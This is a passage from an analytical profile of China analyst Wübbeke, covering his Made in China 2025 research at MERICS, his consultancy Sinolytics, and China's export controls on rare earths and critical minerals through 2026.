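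The plan itself had a large effect on Western policy. The Wire China counted 116 mentions of it in the 2018 US government report that justified tariffs on Chinese goods, and CNN (2018) called it one of the central American justifications for the trade fight. The plan also helped motivate a 2018 law that strengthened American reviews of foreign takeovers. That law resembles MERICS's advice, but this doesn't show that MERICS influenced it. The United States already had a review system, and had used it against a Chinese bid for the German machine maker Aixtron by the time Meissner and Wübbeke wrote their article in December 2016.

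In 2016 the Chinese appliance maker Midea made a successful bid for Kuka, Germany's best-known robot company. Wübbeke, who gives this takeover more weight than any report, told The Wire China that it was a turning point in how Germany saw China, and that blocking Chinese investment became much easier afterwards. The MERICS report raised little concern about the deal as business, because Midea was mostly private and said it had financed the purchase privately, but the report predicted that Kuka's knowledge would end up in China. The report probably gave officials figures and arguments for a worry they already had.

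The main criticism concerns import substitution. The Wire China argues that self-sufficiency was not a primary goal at first and became one only as relations with the West worsened. Mischer makes the milder claim that the plan was initially meant to keep China's growth from stalling before the country became rich, and that self-sufficiency was one of its aims. If The Wire China is right, foreign alarm and American sanctions helped produce the policy that China's critics feared.

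Against this, the roadmap with its market-share targets dates from September 2015, almost three years before the American tariffs, and in 2017 the European Chamber read the plan much as MERICS had. Wübbeke and his co-authors also discussed the danger of stalled growth at length in 2016, and substitution could be a means to growth. American pressure then made substitution more urgent. Beijing stopped using the plan's name in 2018, but Zenglein and Holzmann found its aims unchanged a year later.

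The criticism that Western analysts made the plan look too coherent is stronger. Wübbeke and colleagues called it a "masterplan" and described its policies as strategically interlinked, although they also devoted a chapter to its waste and poor coordination. Some of the roadmap's famous targets were looser than they appeared. Blaugher and Gordon note that, for chips, the roadmap contained projections of market size rather than explicit goals. By the end of 2018 the government had issued 445 documents on how to carry out the plan, and it kept revising the targets. Wübbeke told The Wire China in 2025 that the strategy was "still alive and more successful than ever", and attributed part of that success to its clear name and good marketing.

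## What has he done at Sinolytics?

Sinolytics is a limited company in Berlin with a second office in Beijing. It gives its founding year as 2017, while GPPi gives 2018. Both could be right, since people often work together before they register a company.

It is less clear whether Wübbeke was a founder. Terzer calls him a co-founder, and when she asked what gap he had seen "when you founded the company", he answered without correcting her. But on its "about" page, the firm calls only its chief executive, Björn Conrad, a founder. TechNode lists Wübbeke as a director, which seems to be the rank below managing partner, because his colleague Luisa Kinzius went from director to managing partner. A founder can start as a director, so the title doesn't show whether he was one. The company's file in the German commercial register, under HRB 199715 B, should name the first shareholders.

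Sinolytics drew heavily on MERICS for its people. Conrad had been the institute's vice president for research. Mirjam Meissner, who shared Wübbeke's post there, also moved to the firm, joining as a senior analyst according to GPPi's *Mirjam Meissner*. Three of the five people who wrote the Made in China 2025 report now help run the consultancy.

### Advice for paying clients

Sinolytics monitors Chinese policy, assesses regulations, researches competitors and draws up geopolitical scenarios. Its clients are mostly multinational companies, along with investors, associations and public institutions. A sub-brand called Geolytics offers similar advice on other countries. Wübbeke told Terzer that his team goes through a client's supply chain, factories and research sites to find where politics could interrupt the business.

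This work differs from think-tank research. According to Baito's directory entry *Mercator Institute for China Studies*, MERICS is a non-profit institute set up by a private foundation, and it publishes extensively. Sinolytics sells its research, and a company that pays for a study of its own weak points has good reason to keep it private. Outsiders can read only what Sinolytics gives away, which also serves as advertising: short articles, one-page "Radars" with a chart and a contact address, and the occasional longer paper.

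The longest Sinolytics publication with Wübbeke's name on it is *Chokepoint Politics*, a white paper on export controls written with Catarata. It describes the situation as of June 2025. The paper links to many of its sources but gives none for some of its market shares, although Wübbeke told Terzer that whenever he sees a statistic he asks what the primary source is. Two of the links carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, so someone on the team apparently used it to find those pages, which is fine if they then read them.

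Sinolytics has changed its description of him as the market has changed. In April 2024 it listed his subjects as cars, mechanical engineering, cybersecurity and sustainability, and mentioned raw materials only as the topic of his doctorate. By June 2026 it put rare earths, critical minerals and export controls first, and called him a world authority rather than "a leading expert". Neither profile reflects how he spends most of his time. In July 2026 he told Terzer that about 90 per cent of his work concerned semiconductors, which the newer profile mentions only once. He works on chip makers' capacity, their dependencies and China's efforts to produce more chips at home, and thinks that chip supply chains are especially vulnerable to political tension.

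One of the firm's larger public studies seems to be his colleagues' work rather than his. In August 2019 the European Chamber (2019) and Sinolytics published *The Digital Hand*, about China's corporate social credit system, which rates companies on whether they comply with regulations. DW, the German broadcaster, names Conrad as an author, and Sinolytics lists Meissner as its specialist on the subject.

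### China's export controls since 2023

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before selling a listed good abroad. China passed an Export Control Law in 2020 and first used it on critical minerals in August 2023, when it restricted gallium and germanium. Graphite and antimony followed, then tungsten and four other metals in February 2025. By May 2025 Wübbeke and Catarata counted 240 raw-material items on the list, up from none in early 2023. Most are "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

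In April 2025 China added seven rare earths to its export controls, including dysprosium and terbium, along with the magnets that contain those two. It left out neodymium and praseodymium, but the rule still hit car makers hard because dysprosium helps the magnets in electric motors withstand heat.

The white paper is most useful on how licensing works. An exporter applies to a provincial office of the commerce ministry, normally for each shipment, and has to name the end user. A bureau in Beijing reviews the application and sends a recommendation to the ministry's leaders. The ministry has 45 days to decide, but there is no deadline if the cabinet and the Central Military Commission must also approve. To block a shipment, officials usually leave the application unanswered rather than refuse it, so that foreign governments have no decision to protest against.

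A silent refusal like this is hard to tell from a backlog. Wübbeke and Catarata estimate that the bureau had 40 to 60 staff, with about five people in each of its two licensing offices, and by June 2025 it reportedly faced tens of thousands of applications. They suggest that the system may simply have been failing, but also write that lasting delays could only be a deliberate move against foreign industry. That goes too far, because an office of five people can stay behind for a long time. Their better evidence of a deliberate move is that Chinese-owned factories in Vietnam kept receiving magnets with dysprosium while other buyers waited.

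Ford stopped making its Explorer for a week in May 2025, and Suzuki halted production of a version of the Swift. Some European parts plants suspended output too, according to The Financial Express' *China's rare earth export curbs hit Europe's auto industry* (2025). BMW, Mercedes and Volkswagen kept their factories running. Magnets without dysprosium needed no licence, but even they were late because Chinese officials were checking their contents. Some European companies had to disclose trade secrets, such as the design of their motors, to show what they wanted the magnets for.

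China went much further on 9 October 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Export Controls*, the new rules covered five more rare earths and required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for their own exports if a product contained more than 0.1 per cent of these elements or used Chinese technology. They also banned rare-earth exports for foreign militaries by default. After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also suspended a December 2024 ban on selling certain metals to the United States and extended that suspension, but a ban on sales to the American military remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control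 on strategic metals* (2026). The April 2025 licence requirements also remain, according to Pitts (2026).

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for the American military (December 2024) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and some magnets (April 2025) | In force |
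| Wider rare-earth, battery and graphite rules (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

### What he found, forecast and advised

A few weeks after the October announcement, Wübbeke (2025) argued in *China's export controls* that how strictly China enforced its controls now mattered more than whether they existed. He found three patterns in Chinese exports of 15 controlled materials since 2023. Exports of graphite hardly changed, while those of antimony, lutetium, tellurium and bismuth fell steeply and stayed down. A third group fell and then recovered at least partly. Magnets, molybdenum and scandium passed their old level, but dysprosium, terbium, yttrium and tungsten remained well below theirs. Gallium fitted none of these patterns because its exports collapsed and recovered twice.

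The figures support his claim that a buyer can learn little from a listing alone. They are less informative about graphite, because China controlled only certain grades and the total could hold steady even if sales of those grades stopped. Totals also don't show who is getting the material. His colleague Heinlein (2025), in *China's REE export controls*, found that shipments of the seven rare earths to the United States fell from over $20 million in March 2025 to under $1 million in July, while South Korea and Japan recovered faster. Gallium had followed the same pattern in 2023, when exports to Germany, Japan and South Korea resumed after two or three months, but direct exports to the United States did not resume in the period the white paper covers.

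The white paper's forecasts of which goods China would restrict next were largely accurate. In June 2025 Wübbeke and Catarata expected restrictions on more rare earths, more kinds of synthetic graphite and more battery technology. The October rules included all of these, as CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025) and ChinaTalk's list of elements confirm. But they had named dozens of candidates, so some were likely to be right. They had expected a ban on battery cells only in an extreme scenario, yet China put lithium batteries under control within four months, though it required licences rather than banning exports. They also did not foresee the rule for foreign companies' exports, which was the most drastic part of the package.

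The authors also correctly expected China to extend its sanctions beyond American companies. China keeps lists of companies that its exporters may not supply, and the white paper found only American names on them. One was Skydio, a drone maker that lost its sole battery supplier and had to ration batteries. In July 2026 China barred sales of dual-use goods to 14 European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, according to SMM's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026). The EU had sanctioned 14 Chinese and Hong Kong companies the day before.

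Wübbeke and Catarata advised companies to trace their suppliers' suppliers and to hold three to six months' stock of the riskiest materials. The advice on stocks fits their evidence, since gallium exports took two to three months to restart. Tracing suppliers is sensible too, but Sinolytics also sells this as a service. Wübbeke argued for it better in 2026, when he told Terzer that moving a direct supplier from China to Vietnam achieves little if that supplier still buys its inputs in China. He worried that "de-risking", the effort to reduce such dependence, could turn into "cosmetics".

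They recommended that the EU identify goods China needs from Europe and be ready to restrict them in return. They also recommended asking for simpler licences, ideally general ones covering all member states. The United States seems to have got further in securing simpler licences. Pillsbury, a law firm, quotes a White House statement that China would issue general licences for American users. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry was still offering to help with licence reviews for Europe and wanted favours for Chinese buyers in exchange, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

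### Have China's motives changed?

In 2013 Wübbeke found that conservation, environmental protection and help for domestic manufacturers explained China's export quotas better than power politics did. The white paper largely keeps to this explanation for the earlier restrictions, describing them as mainly economic, but it doesn't mention conservation or the environment. It explains the years since 2023 differently, saying that China now uses export controls for national security and to put pressure on other countries.

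The design of the controls supports his view. A quota limits total exports but leaves exporters to find the buyers, which is enough to keep metals cheap at home. A licence that names the end user lets officials choose between buyers, which is far more useful for applying pressure. The old quotas also did not cover magnets. If the government cared only about its magnet industry, it would hardly have put export controls on some of that industry's best products in April 2025, or eased licensing for three American car makers around the time of trade talks.

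Most recent studies agree that leverage is one reason for China's export controls, but they differ on how much other reasons matter. The EU's Institute for Security Studies, or EUISS (2026), writes of a "critical raw material weapon". Arcesati and Gunter, in *China's multi-purpose export controls raise pressure on Europe to derisk*, a commentary from Wübbeke's old institute, see the controls expanding from a few security-related items to whole sectors. By contrast, Kam (2025), in *China's Governance of Rare Earths and its Global Implications*, argues that China's domestic aims could lead it to keep or tighten the controls even without a trade war.

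The trade figures suggest that the industrial motive is still strong. In *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Sanderson (2026) found that the April controls barely reduced magnet exports for 2025 as a whole, while exports of heavy rare-earth oxides fell, especially to Japan and the United States. The old quotas favoured Chinese magnet makers in the same way. The price gap between China and the rest of the world has also returned. Wübbeke and Catarata report that European buyers were paying 273 per cent more for bismuth than Chinese buyers, and over 160 per cent more for gallium. China also bans the export of its technology for refining rare earths, which does more to prevent foreign competition than to keep the metals out of weapons.

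Sanderson concludes that Beijing wants both to dominate magnet making and to control who gets material with military uses. This seems more accurate than the white paper's description of a shift from one motive to the other, and Wübbeke and Catarata themselves write elsewhere that security now complements industrial policy. China's dominance of magnet making also made the second aim achievable, because withholding magnets would have been a much weaker threat before.

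None of this overturns the 2013 finding, because what China did in 2025 is poor evidence of what it wanted in 2010. Wübbeke and Catarata write that Chinese strategists began refining the use of foreign dependence as a "trump card" about a decade ago, which would be after the quotas, but they cite no source for this. But the finding would have been a poor guide to later policy. In January 2026 China imposed dual-use controls on Japan, and Global Times reports that Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82 per cent in the first half of the year. Beijing had denied the alleged embargo of 2010, but it announced these restrictions itself, and it is hard to see why a policy meant only to help Chinese factories would single out one country.
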